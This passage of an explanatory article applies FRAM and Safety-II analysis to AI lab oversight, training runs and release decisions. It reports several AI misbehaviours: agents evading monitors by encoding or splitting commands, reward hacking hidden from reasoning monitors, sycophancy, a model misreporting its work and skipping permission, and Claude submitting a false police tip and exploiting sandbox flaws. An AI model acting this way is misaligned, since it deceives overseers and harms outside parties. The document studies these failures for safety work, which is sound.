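| All weeks | 21% | 8.0% | 80.2 of 1,000 |

Of every 1,000 faults, 80 get past both checks, almost all of them in busy weeks. Multiplying the checks' average miss rates (21% of 21%) gives only 4.4%, or 44 in 1,000, because it treats the checks as independent.

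The general rule is:

E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X,Y)

X is 1 when the first check misses a fault and 0 when it catches it, and Y is defined the same way for the second check. E is the average, so E[XY] is the share of faults that both checks miss. Cov(X,Y) is the covariance, which measures how far X and Y vary together. Each check's miss rate is always 19 percentage points above or below its average, and the two rates are always above or below together, so the covariance is 0.19 × 0.19 = 0.0361. Adding 0.0441, the share that both would miss if the checks were independent, gives E[XY] = 0.0802.

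Now suppose the lab schedules the work so that one team's busy weeks are always the other's quiet ones. The covariance becomes −0.0361, and the share of faults that both checks miss falls to 0.8%, a tenth of what it was, even though each check still misses 21% on its own. Halving the first check's miss rate in every week while keeping the shared deadline would only reduce that share to 4.0%.

The shared deadline explains this result, and reliability engineers have long allowed for such common-cause failures. A FRAM model can show that the two checks depend on the same date, which an analyst who examines them separately might never notice. The example assumes that, within any one week, the checks make their mistakes independently. If the second team reads the first team's conclusions before starting, the figure could be worse than 8.0%.

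### Damping and amplifying

In the last step, analysts look for ways to manage the variability they have found. *Introduction to FRAM* describes this as monitoring how resonance develops, damping variability that may lead to unwanted outcomes, and amplifying variability that may lead to wanted ones. Staggering the two teams' busy weeks is an example of damping.

FRAM lacks a structured procedure for getting from a model to recommendations, as Grabbe and Du (2025) note in *FRAMalyse*, a description of a new software tool. Carlucci and colleagues mostly recommend things to measure, such as monitoring coverage, the time from an alert to an intervention, and the number of agent-written changes per available reviewer. A lab could pair measurements with remedies as follows. The remedies for upgrades and saturation adapt requirements from elsewhere in Carlucci and colleagues' paper, and those for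 drift and anchoring are illustrative.

| Pattern | What to measure | How to damp it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards drift together | Number and age of permission exceptions | Give every exception an expiry date |
| An upgrade outruns the safeguards | Days between a model's arrival and the monitor's recalibration | Restrict the new model to what the current safeguards can cover |
| The agent's code becomes the standard | Share of tests that the agent wrote | Set aside affected tests until someone rebuilds them from independent sources |
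| The explanation anchors the reviewer | Faults found when a second reviewer sees only the code | Show the code first and the explanation afterwards |

A remedy is a new function with its own variability. If exceptions expire every month, someone has to renew them, and in a busy month that person may renew the whole list without reading it. Analysts should therefore add the remedy to the model and trace the couplings again before recommending it.

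A lab can also amplify variability that helps. For example, if some reviewers already ask developers to split large changes, and the smaller changes turn out to contain fewer undetected faults, the lab could give developers a tool that makes splitting easy. Amplifying helpful variability is where FRAM differs most from a search for weaknesses, although none of the four patterns from Carlucci and colleagues describes a beneficial resonance.

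### Scoring variability with Monte Carlo simulation

According to Hollnagel, FRAM is mainly qualitative because there is no generally accepted way to express variability in numbers. Several research groups have tried to develop one. Patriarca, Di Gravio and Costantino use Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn values.

Experts first assign scores to the possible states of an output:

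| Score | Timing | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | On time | Precise |
| 2 | Too early | Acceptable |
| 3 | Too late | Imprecise |
| 4 | Not at all | Wrong |

For each coupling, they also judge whether the receiving function amplifies the variability (a factor of 2), damps it (0.5) or leaves it alone (1). They make this judgement separately for timing and precision. A final factor represents working conditions such as workload or weather, so one bad day can raise the scores of many functions together. The score for a coupling is the product of all five numbers:

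timing × precision × timing factor × precision factor × conditions

Suppose the monitor's risk score reaches a code reviewer too late (3), but its content is acceptable (2). The lateness amplifies the variability of the review (2), the content has no effect on it (1), and the week is fairly busy (2). Multiplying these values gives the coupling a score of 3 × 2 × 2 × 1 × 2 = 24.

Patriarca, Di Gravio and Costantino tried the method on runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when it should not be. Three experts supplied the numbers for a model with 24 functions, including the probabilities that determined how timing and precision varied from run to run. The researchers called a coupling critical if its score passed 24 in more than 5% of 1,000 runs. The coupling between pilot-controller radio communication and aircraft crossing a runway passed that score in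 none of the runs under the mildest conditions and in 77% under the worst, which combined controllers in poor condition with a major disruption such as a blackout.

The 77% is the share of simulated runs in which a score that experts invented passed a threshold that the researchers chose. It is not the probability of a collision or a misunderstood instruction. The scale rates late outputs as more variable than early ones, but nothing establishes that a late output is three times as variable as a punctual one. If the experts had given lateness a 2 instead of a 3, the monitor's coupling in the lab example would have scored 16 instead of 24.

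The scores can still help a team compare couplings or scenarios under one set of assumptions, and experts must state their judgements openly to produce them. But each score applies to a single coupling, so a lab cannot use a chain of critical couplings to work out how often two checks will miss the same fault, which was the quantity that mattered in the busy-weeks example. The paper leaves validation against real data to later research.

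Newer tools have made the calculations easier, but it is still unclear what the numbers mean. In Grabbe and Du's program, users set every numerical value themselves. The program also leaves out feedback loops and changes in behaviour over time, so it would be a poor fit for drifting safeguards or a codebase that slowly fills with the agent's work. For many functions, a lab can do better than expert ratings by using its logs to measure frequencies, such as how often the risk score arrived after the merge.

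### How the results compare with STPA

Carlucci and colleagues analysed the same lab with STPA, a method that looks for unsafe control actions and missing feedback. They found, for example, that an order to shut down an agent could come too late because the approval procedure is slow or the warning is stuck in a queue. They produced about 250 such scenarios with an AI model's help, then condensed them into about 30 types.

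The researchers describe the two methods as complementary. They say STPA finds gaps in the design of the controls, whereas FRAM finds ways that ordinary use can weaken well-designed controls. The contrast is less sharp in their results, because the STPA list also includes two forms of gradual weakening. Supervisors can stop examining an agent's outputs because past ones were good, and they can become harder to alarm after many harmless warnings. FRAM added an account of how several safeguards could weaken together under the same pressure.

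The methods also require different evidence. A lab can answer many STPA questions, such as who has the authority to halt an agent, from a sufficiently detailed description of its controls. To find out whether reviews are getting worse, it needs measurements over time. Carlucci and colleagues recommend starting with a third method, STECA, to find responsibilities missing from published policies, then doing STPA and finally FRAM. Using STECA, they found, for instance, that public documents describe permission rules without naming who keeps them up to date. The drift pattern describes what might happen if nobody does. They ran all three methods in parallel, however, so the recommended order is untested.

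### Limits of the lab model

FRAM is meant to model work-as-done, but a model built from public documents describes work-as-imagined, so the four patterns are hypotheses for a lab to check. For example, documents can show that a reviewer receives the agent's explanation together with the code, but not whether she reads it first or finds fewer faults when she does. The researchers did not rank the patterns by likelihood or severity because they had no data to do so.

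They also depended heavily on judgement. An AI model helped them identify couplings and suggested candidate patterns, which they acknowledge may have skewed what they considered. The problem would be worse if a lab asked its own agent to look for weaknesses in that agent's oversight, because the agent would be helping to set the standard for judging itself. The team discarded two patterns. One, in which an agent smuggled out data through the side effects of its work, was unrealistic given the controls they had assumed. The other, in which the control software decayed, turned out to be ordinary software maintenance. Reporting the discarded patterns makes the analysis easier to judge, but another team might have kept them, and Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to produce different models. The available guidance does not prevent this. Sujan, Pickup, de Vos and colleagues (2022)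 warn in *Operationalising FRAM in Healthcare* that its gaps can lead to misuse and disappointing results.

The most serious limit for a frontier lab is the assumption that everyone is trying to do the job well under imperfect conditions. None of the four patterns requires an agent to work against its controls, and FRAM cannot represent one that does. Yet the documents behind the FRAM model already include examples, such as coding agents that OpenAI's monitor had flagged for getting around restrictions by encoding commands, splitting them into pieces or calling other copies of the same AI model.

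An agent of that kind would choose when to introduce its faults. In the example of the two checks, faults arrive equally often in quiet and busy weeks, and 8.0% get past both checks. If an agent could introduce its faults only in busy weeks, 16% would get past both.

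## Applying the method to training runs

Carlucci and colleagues' published FRAM model covers a coding agent at work inside a lab, but not model training. A lab that wants a FRAM model of training has to build its own, and developers' technical reports are a reasonable place to start. *K2-Horizon* (2026), an unusually detailed report, describes how the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence trained six open models, the largest with 375 billion parameters.

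### What varies in an ordinary run

In pre-training, usually the longest stage, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. The loss measures how bad its predictions are. At each step the training program processes one batch of text and adjusts the model slightly. Training K2's largest model took 450,000 steps, and the system saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps.

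Hardware fails throughout a training run. While training OPT-175B, a 2022 language model, Meta recorded at least 35 manual restarts in about two months because of hardware failures. By 2024, software handled most restarts. While training its largest Llama 3 model, Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days, 419 of them unexpected, but staff had to intervene significantly only three times. The K2 Team likewise treats automatic restarts as routine and reserves "intervention" for deliberate human changes to a run's configuration, data or code.

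The loss also spikes now and then, usually briefly. In the first phase of K2's largest run, half the spikes lasted four steps or fewer. Their causes differ. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two early spikes to stretches of data with very little variety, such as a single repeated token. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek links its spikes to extreme values in the parts of the network that handle only some of the tokens. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) reports that researchers who replayed the same batches from different checkpoints did not get the same spikes, so bad data cannot be the whole explanation.

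Staff can respond to a spike by restarting from the latest checkpoint or by rolling back to an earlier one. The K2 Team rolled its largest model back 40 times, and 35 of those rollbacks followed a spike. Among its smaller models, the number of rollbacks varied widely even between similar runs. The team trained four smaller models on the same text with the same recipe. The model with 3.7 billion parameters needed one rollback and the one with 7 billion needed 43. A model with 32 billion parameters saw exactly the same batches as the 7-billion one and needed 13.

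Developers also change the data on purpose. After 210,000 steps, the K2 Team gave its largest model more web text and replaced some source code with examples of reasoning about code. The average loss rose from 0.88 just before the change to 1.10 just after. The new text may have been harder to predict, so the rise does not mean the model had become worse.

### Cost and safety

Most of this variation costs money and does no other known harm. The deepest rollback of K2's largest model threw away 4,217 steps, or about 141 billion tokens, which is just under 1% of that model's pre-training. But the same events can matter for safety in particular circumstances, and a lab should check for those:

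| Event | Usual cost | When it bears on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware fault and restart | Lost computing time | The run resumes without its monitors or with weaker isolation |
| Loss spike | Discarded steps | Staff change the training method after evaluators have tested an earlier checkpoint |
| New data mix | A period of higher loss | The new data teach a dangerous skill or get around an earlier filter |
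| New tasks or scoring in reinforcement learning | Extra trial runs | The model learns to earn points by cheating |
| Manual intervention | Engineers' time | Someone silences a security alarm to keep the run going |

A change to the data or the scoring deserves more of a safety team's attention than a broken machine, even if the machine causes more disruption. The checkpoint sent to evaluation should come with a list of these changes.

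### What an uneventful run leaves out

DeepSeek reported in 2024 that it had trained DeepSeek-V3 without any rollbacks. That is a real achievement, but a run without rollbacks may still include interventions. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes a very stable run that never went back to an earlier checkpoint, but it also reports that the developers began clipping extreme values partway through training, after seeing obvious loss spikes. A Safety-II study would examine how they noticed the spikes, found the source and changed the method during the run, none of which is recorded in a count of rollbacks.

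Loss curves can hide work in a similar way. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) shows an unsmoothed curve with only one spike, although it omits the first steps for clarity. But a single curve can show only one path through training. K2's records also include the branches that staff abandoned when they resumed from a checkpoint. In the first phase of the largest run, the path that led to the finished model had 83 spikes and the abandoned branches had 184, so a curve of the successful path alone would leave out 69% of the spikes that people and software had to deal with.

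The written settings can be wrong as well. The first few attempts to train Trinity Large went badly because parts of the network stopped receiving their share of the work. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), engineers tried several remedies, including a lower learning rate (smaller adjustments at each step), and then added a term meant to stabilise training, but a bug set its weight to zero. Someone who read only the plan could have credited the run's stability to this term, even though it had no effect.

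*Reversible Foundations* (2026) reports that abrupt changes in the data threatened to destabilise the training of a 120-billion-parameter model, and that blending the old and new data helped. Because no saved trace of this exists, the paper labels the claim "recollection-grade" and gives no numbers. Labs could use the same label in their own logs to record adjustments that often would not be written down otherwise.

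### One run as six functions

A simple FRAM model of pre-training needs about six functions. K2's largest run supplies an example of each:

| Function | Example from the run | How the output can vary |
|---|---|---|
| To prepare data | A new mix after 210,000 steps | Easier or harder text, duplicates, faulty sequences |
| To train the model | Updated weights and a loss at every step | Smooth progress or spikes |
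| To watch signals | Software reads the last 35 minutes of losses every half hour | Late, missed or false alarms |
| To intervene | An engineer chooses how far to roll back | Too late, too shallow or deeper than necessary |
| To resume the run | The system relaunches from the chosen checkpoint | The trouble is gone or comes back |
| To record the work | Logs of both the final path and abandoned branches | Missing reasons, settings that do not match the code |

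Near step 199,555 of the first phase, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from step 199,500 and failed again at almost the same place. Over ten resumes, six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked within the next few steps. A rollback to step 196,000 got the run past that point, but new spikes appeared further on. The run resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 got it through.

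The K2 Team left the monitor free to resume the run repeatedly because several failures at one step indicate that the checkpoint needs attention, though in a list of incidents this might look like a monitor stuck in a loop. The arrangement couples three functions, since watching triggers resuming and repeated resuming signals an engineer to intervene. It works only if an engineer is looking. Someone studying it would ask how many repeats it usually takes before anyone acts, whether nights and weekends are different, and why the engineers went back 3,500 steps from the failing checkpoint on one occasion and 500 on the other.

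The lab should probably support that last adjustment. A fixed rule of 500 steps might not have solved the earlier problem, and one of 3,500 would have wasted computing time on the later one. Engineers could keep choosing the depth themselves and log their reasons. The repeated resuming is a better candidate for damping. For instance, the system could page someone after the fifth failure at the same step, which would keep the useful signal and reduce wasted attempts.

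A less obvious coupling runs from the data to the monitor. The monitor triggers a rollback if the loss stays above 0.97 for ten consecutive steps and exceeds 1.2 at least once. The ten-step requirement prevents a single noisy step from triggering a rollback. These thresholds suit a run whose loss is normally about 0.88, but in the second phase the average loss was still 1.01 after 50,000 steps. With the same thresholds, many normal stretches would have met the ten-step requirement, and one noisy step above 1.2 could then have triggered a rollback.

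The K2 Team states that staff must retune the thresholds if the loss range shifts. In FRAM terms, the thresholds are a control on the function "to watch signals", and a new data mix can make them outdated. The lab should damp this variability by making new thresholds a precondition for any change of data. Otherwise, retuning depends on whoever changes the data remembering to tell whoever maintains the monitor.

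Signals can also shift for reasons unrelated to the model's behaviour. When the training of Mellum2 moved to another cluster of machines, a logged measure of how evenly work was spread within the model changed. The cause was a difference in how the software added up the numbers, and training quality did not materially suffer, so the shift gave engineers no reason to adjust the model.

Quick recovery from a training failure does not always keep it from happening again. Simple rollbacks restored DeepSeek-V4's training temporarily, but the loss spikes recurred, so DeepSeek looked for ways to prevent them. It found two techniques that worked, though it says it does not yet fully understand why. A lab that praised its engineers only for recovering quickly might never have looked for such techniques.

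### The penalty that reached the model's reasoning

A loss spike is visible, but a signal can also improve while the behaviour it is meant to measure gets worse. This is more dangerous for a study of successful work, and Google has reported a clear case.

Reward hacking occurs when a model earns a high score through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task, for example by tampering with a test instead of fixing the program. The habit may spread beyond the task. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, recounts a 2025 Anthropic finding that models which learned to reward-hack in training went on to misbehave in unrelated settings.

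Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors can read it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. As it went on, openly discussed shortcuts appeared to become much rarer, and hacking-related terms in the reasoning fell by 61%.

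Features of the model's solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, although anyone who watched only its reasoning would have concluded that it was learning to behave. The share of hacks it committed without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the beginning to 36.4% by the end.

Some rough arithmetic shows how misleading the wording was. Suppose that the 26% rise in suspicious features reflects an equal rise in actual hacks, and start from 100 of them:

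| | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 | up 26% |
| Hacks the model mentioned | 88.8 | 80.1 | down 10% |
| Hacks it did not mention | 11.2 | 45.9 | up 310% |
| Hacking-related terms (start = 100) | 100 | 39 | down 61% |

On these assumptions, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, and openly mentioned hacks fell far less than the vocabulary did. The exact figures depend on how well the suspicious features track real hacks.

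Google also had a comparable run from after it hid the model's thoughts. In that run, the hacking-related wording stayed about constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall. One small run is enough to show that the effect can happen, but not how large it would be in a production model. Dragan and Popa give this result as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

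In a FRAM model, the reasoning is an output of "to train the model" and an input to "to watch signals". The accident added a coupling in the other direction, because training now put optimization pressure on the reasoning that the monitors read. A diagram drawn from the plan would omit this coupling because nobody intended it. To find it, an analyst would have to check what the scoring code actually received.

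This run is also an awkward case for Safety-II. If a lab defined a good run as one with few mentions of cheating, it would have counted this run as a success, and staff might have studied it for practices to copy. A lab should judge success partly by evidence that was not used in training, such as a close reading of a random sample of solutions. It most needs to damp adjustments that put pressure on the reasoning itself, however much they improve its metrics.

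### What a control chart can and cannot do

Engineers had ways of studying routine work long before Safety-II. One of them is the control chart, which plots a measurement over time and marks the range that ordinary variation should produce. For counts of independent events, the standard deviation is about the square root of the mean, and the usual limits lie three standard deviations either side. A lab with a mean of 9 interventions a week would get:

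9 ± 3√9 = 9 ± 9, or 0 to 18

A week with 19 interventions would need an explanation. If interventions were independent and came at a steady rate, chance alone would produce such a week about one week in 400. This calculation takes little time or effort and others can check it, so a lab should do it whether or not it uses FRAM.

The chart has two weaknesses here. First, its lower limit is zero, so it can never flag a week with suspiciously few interventions. If the alarm system broke and nobody intervened for seven days, the point would still lie within the limits. This is less of a problem with higher counts, which raise the lower limit. Llama 3 had about 54 unexpected interruptions a week, which gives limits of roughly 32 and 76. Second, interventions often come in clusters. K2's forty-odd resumes from one checkpoint would look like a very bad week on a chart of resumes, although they all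 came from one difficult stretch of training. Counting difficult stretches instead of resumes would help.

Even a well-designed chart does not explain how the usual weeks succeed. Suppose two weeks each have nine interventions, exactly the average. In one, engineers made nine rollbacks and wrote down their reasons. In the other, they made five rollbacks and raised an alarm threshold four times because the alerts kept waking them up. A separate chart for threshold changes would show the difference, but the lab has to know that such changes matter before it thinks to count them.

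A lab would find this out by studying ordinary weeks, and interviews or a careful reading of the logs might be enough. FRAM adds a prompt to ask what each function depends on, which would lead an analyst from a new data mix to an outdated alarm. However, the K2 Team spotted that dependence without FRAM, so the example doesn't show that experienced engineers need the method. FRAM is more likely to help where a dependence crosses teams, as when one group writes the scoring code and another reads the model's reasoning. A lab could run control charts all the time and use FRAM only before planned changes to the data, scoring or monitors, to check which alarms and tests still depend on the old arrangement.

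## Applying the method to evaluations and release decisions

Engineers usually know within hours whether a rollback has worked, but after a release, weeks can pass before anyone notices harm, and usually nobody notices any. A lab that wants to learn from its successful releases therefore has to define what counts as success.

### What counts as a successful decision

The obvious answer, that no harm followed, invites outcome bias. This is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-makers knew or could have found out. Quality and outcome can come apart:

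| | No known harm | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful decision** | Evaluators finish their tests, the lab resolves their doubts, and the model behaves as expected | The lab does the same work, but users find a danger that no reasonable test would have covered |
| **Careless decision** | The lab skips its chemistry tests, and the model happens to know little chemistry | The lab skips its chemistry tests, and the model gives someone dangerous instructions |

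A harmless outcome reveals little about whether a release decision was careful. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 release decisions, labs make 800 carefully and 200 carelessly, and 2% of the careful ones and 10% of the careless ones lead to harm. Then 964 releases do no harm, and 180 of those (19%) were careless, only slightly below the 20% among all releases. Harm is more informative, since 20 of the 36 harmful releases were careless, but assuming carelessness after every harmful release would be wrong in 16 cases.

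A better definition of success uses criteria that an observer can check at the time. A release decision succeeds if the relevant evidence arrived in time, the decision-makers answered objections and respected the limits they had set, and staff caught errors before release. By this definition, a decision to hold a model back can also succeed. The lab still tracks harm as a separate measure.

| Criterion | What to look for | How it can mislead |
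|---|---|---|
| Evidence arrived in time | Time between the last result and the decision, and the share of planned tests completed | A report may be punctual because someone cut the tests short |
| Decision-makers answered objections | A written reply to each objection, with evidence that bears on it | Staff may have stopped objecting |
| Decision-makers respected limits | Thresholds dated before the results, and a name and reason for each exception | The thresholds may be too loose |
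| Staff caught errors before release | How many errors they found, and at which step | More catches can mean better checking or worse work |

To interpret the last measure, a lab can plant a few known errors, such as a wrong score in a draft report, and count how many the reviewers find. It should tell reviewers beforehand that it does this and, before the decision, remove any planted errors they missed.

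Two people who do not know how the release turned out should then grade the decision independently. This is impossible for well-known failures, which is another reason to grade every decision soon after the lab makes it.

### The steps of an evaluation

A FRAM analyst could treat the five steps of an evaluation as functions. The adjustments below are plausible examples for a lab to check against its own logs.

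| Function | A usual adjustment | A measure |
|---|---|---|
| To choose tests | Evaluators reuse the tests from the last release | New abilities or training data that no test covers |
| To elicit the model's ability | They try fewer prompts, tools or attempts | Staff days and attempts per task, compared with the usual number |
| To run the tests | They start on an earlier version because the final one is late | Share of tests run on the version that the lab releases |
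| To interpret the results | A colleague stands in for an absent specialist | Number of substitutions, and how often a second reader agrees |
| To report | Pages of doubts become one sentence in a summary | Share of written doubts that reach the decision-makers |

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, for example by giving it better instructions or more tries. It is easy to shorten without anyone noticing. Suppose a model solves a certain hard task on 10% of its attempts, and evaluators count the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

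1 − 0.9ⁿ

The model has a 65% chance of getting credit for the task with ten attempts, but only 27% with three. An evaluator who ran out of time after three attempts would report the same model as less capable.

When one function finishes late, another can become less precise. Suppose the evaluators have ten working days before the release meeting: one to choose tests, four for elicitation, three to run the tests, one to interpret the results and one to write the report. The training team delivers the final version three days late, and the meeting date doesn't change. The machines still need three days to run the tests, so the evaluators cut elicitation from four days to one. Their report arrives on time with every test complete, but the score is too low, and the lab may add fewer safeguards than the model requires.

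A manager who saw only that reports arrived on time would find nothing wrong. A lab could damp this variability by requiring a minimum amount of elicitation before reporting a score. It could also postpone the meeting when the model is late.

### The steps of a release decision

A release decision continues after the meeting, because the lab has to watch the model in use and may have to withdraw it.

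| Function | A usual adjustment | A measure |
|---|---|---|
| To assemble evidence | Staff fill gaps with results from an earlier version | Share of results that come from another version |
| To challenge the case for release | A deputy replaces the usual critic, or emails replace a meeting | Time the critics had to read the evidence, and how many objections they raised |
| To decide | Leaders approve a launch on conditions that staff will meet later | Share of conditions met by their due date |
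| To add safeguards | Staff reuse the previous model's filters | Share of safeguards tested on the new model before launch |
| To watch the model in use | Staff read complaints by hand because the automated measures miss a new problem | Time from the first sign of trouble until someone with authority hears of it |
| To reverse the release | Engineers apply a quick partial fix before a full withdrawal | Time to complete each, and the date of the last rehearsal |

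Some adjustments make a release safer. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stricter safeguards as a provisional precaution, although it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the capability threshold that required them. Other teams could handle unfinished evaluations the same way. A study should also check whether anyone later finishes the evaluation, since a precaution can remove the pressure to do so.

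### What four public cases reveal

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed review.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This resembles functional resonance, except that the changes were deliberate rather than everyday variability.

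OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, but none of its deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, which compares users' reactions to the new and old versions, and users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Like the training, such tests look at thumbs-up ratings, so both would tend to favor a model that had learned to please people. In a FRAM model, an analyst could see that user ratings feed both the training and one of the checks on it, though this is easier to notice in hindsight.

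Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their unease against the good results, launched the update and later called this "the wrong call". Outcome bias may have influenced that judgement. But the decision was flawed whatever the outcome, because people can enjoy a model that is bad for them, so high ratings did not resolve the testers' concern. In OpenAI's defence, nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. It may be fairer to fault the decision-makers for not pressing the testers for examples than for overruling them.

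A Safety-II study would also look at the five major updates OpenAI had already made to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. The testers' unease about this update meant little if they had felt uneasy about each earlier one and users had been fine, but it was a strong warning if they had never expressed such unease before. Only people with access to the old test notes can find out which was the case.

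The reversal went better. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as it wanted. Late that night staff changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday they began a full rollback, which they spread over about 24 hours to keep the service stable. Reviewers who looked only for the cause of the failure could miss this work. Insiders could explain who noticed the problem over the weekend, how they got permission to act on a Sunday night and whether anyone had rehearsed the response.

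Anthropic had more trouble recognising that something was wrong. In August and early September 2025, users complained about the quality of Claude's answers. The problems at first looked like normal variation in performance, but they came from three separate infrastructure faults, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses more often than it should have. The symptoms differed between platforms and models, and The Decoder reports that Anthropic admitted the faults had gone unnoticed internally for too long. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a log of status updates, shows that the company had identified the causes and deployed mitigations by 12 September. The company published a technical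 review five days later.

Staff who apply Safety-II expect variability, so they can easily attribute a bad week to normal variation when the cause is a fault. To distinguish the two, a lab could put the same questions to the released model every day on every type of hardware and plot the scores on a control chart. Anthropic acknowledged, in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, that it does not typically share this much detail about its infrastructure, so outsiders cannot compare these weeks with quiet ones. Anthropic's engineers could check how many similar complaints turned out not to involve a fault, and how they usually catch such faults before users do.

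In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after finding a problem before release. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the launch had been days or weeks away. The model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It was also worse at asking permission before going ahead with tasks, and it sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had improved on "model laziness", according to Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. A lab that measured only how much work the model completed might have seen progress.

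In its 2025 account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that it had used evaluations of deception more to track progress than to block launches, and it promised to start blocking launches over such behaviour. Shelving Astra is consistent with that promise. It was also a success by the fourth criterion, because testing caught the problem, though late, before release. Nobody can confirm from the outcome that the decision was right, since the public never used the model.

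The press accounts include OpenAI's reasons but little about how it reached the decision. An internal study would examine who first raised the concern, whether the company had set its thresholds before seeing the results, and whether anyone had proposed a restricted release. It would also compare Astra with models that OpenAI did release. If an earlier model had narrowly passed the same tests, the people who approved it may know something useful about borderline cases.

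The last case concerns evaluations that caused trouble outside the lab. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It submitted a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, saying that it might have information. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of this only when Anthropic told them in October, 81 days later. They found the tip in their records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators.

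Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the false tip with other cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. In separate cases, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its web tool. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal. For the false tip, this was partly because of a spam filter that Anthropic did not run, so the case counts as "no known harm" but not as a success for the evaluation.

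Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations and many details, partly to avoid exposing the organisations' weaknesses. Its staff could still study what outsiders can't. They could count the sessions in which Claude reached a sensitive form and stopped and, if it usually stopped, examine what differed on 18 July. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot finish a task as given. As with OpenAI's long-running model, this trait is presumably also useful, so researchers would need to compare good and bad instances before training it away.

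### Looking again at runs that seemed fine

Anthropic had already found incidents in evaluation records that had seemed uneventful. After the Hugging Face incident, it reviewed its logs of cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents across six of 141,006 runs (quoted in Willison, 2026), or about one run in 23,500. The earliest dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months.

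Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the evaluation environment connected to the internet. The models' instructions had described a simulation without internet access. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found four cases, all in evaluations built by the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

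In FRAM terms, isolation is a precondition of "to run the tests", and here one company depended on another to supply it. A diagram might show that coupling, but only checking the actual connection would show that it had failed. The lab should check the connection as part of starting every run.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a search of the company's recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. The search found sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise of outside systems. It covered ordinary work, as Safety-II recommends, but looked for escapes and faulty settings, as a Safety-I team would. A Safety-II study of the same logs would also examine the runs that went well, for example to learn how engineers usually notice a wrong setting before starting a run.

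### Safety frameworks and reporting laws

Published safety frameworks describe work-as-imagined, which is half of what such a study needs, and reviewers can assess the reasons OpenAI records for accepting the remaining risk. The study also needs a list of the tests that staff shortened, the objections that leaders overruled, and the exceptions that worked well.

Some publications appear whether or not anything has gone wrong. Anthropic issues a system card describing a model's testing with each model release, and a risk report every three to six months. Readers can learn from these what the lab concluded about a model, but seldom that a specialist was away or that the final version arrived late.

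California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law recognises four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
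- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours. Judging by the public accounts, none of the four cases above clearly meets California's definition. A lab could comply fully with its incident-reporting rules without recording anything about a case like the GPT-4o update.

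Two of SB 53's other duties come closer to covering normal work. Large developers must publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model, including a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. These duties create some record of uneventful releases and quiet months. But the summaries concern what the assessments found, and labs do not have to describe how their staff coped when a model arrived late or a reviewer was unavailable.

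Legislators could require that too, but staff would have more reason to hide a shortcut from a regulator than from colleagues, so an internal record is a better place to start.

### A one-page release record

A lab could keep the following record for every release, including the uneventful ones. The example is invented.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
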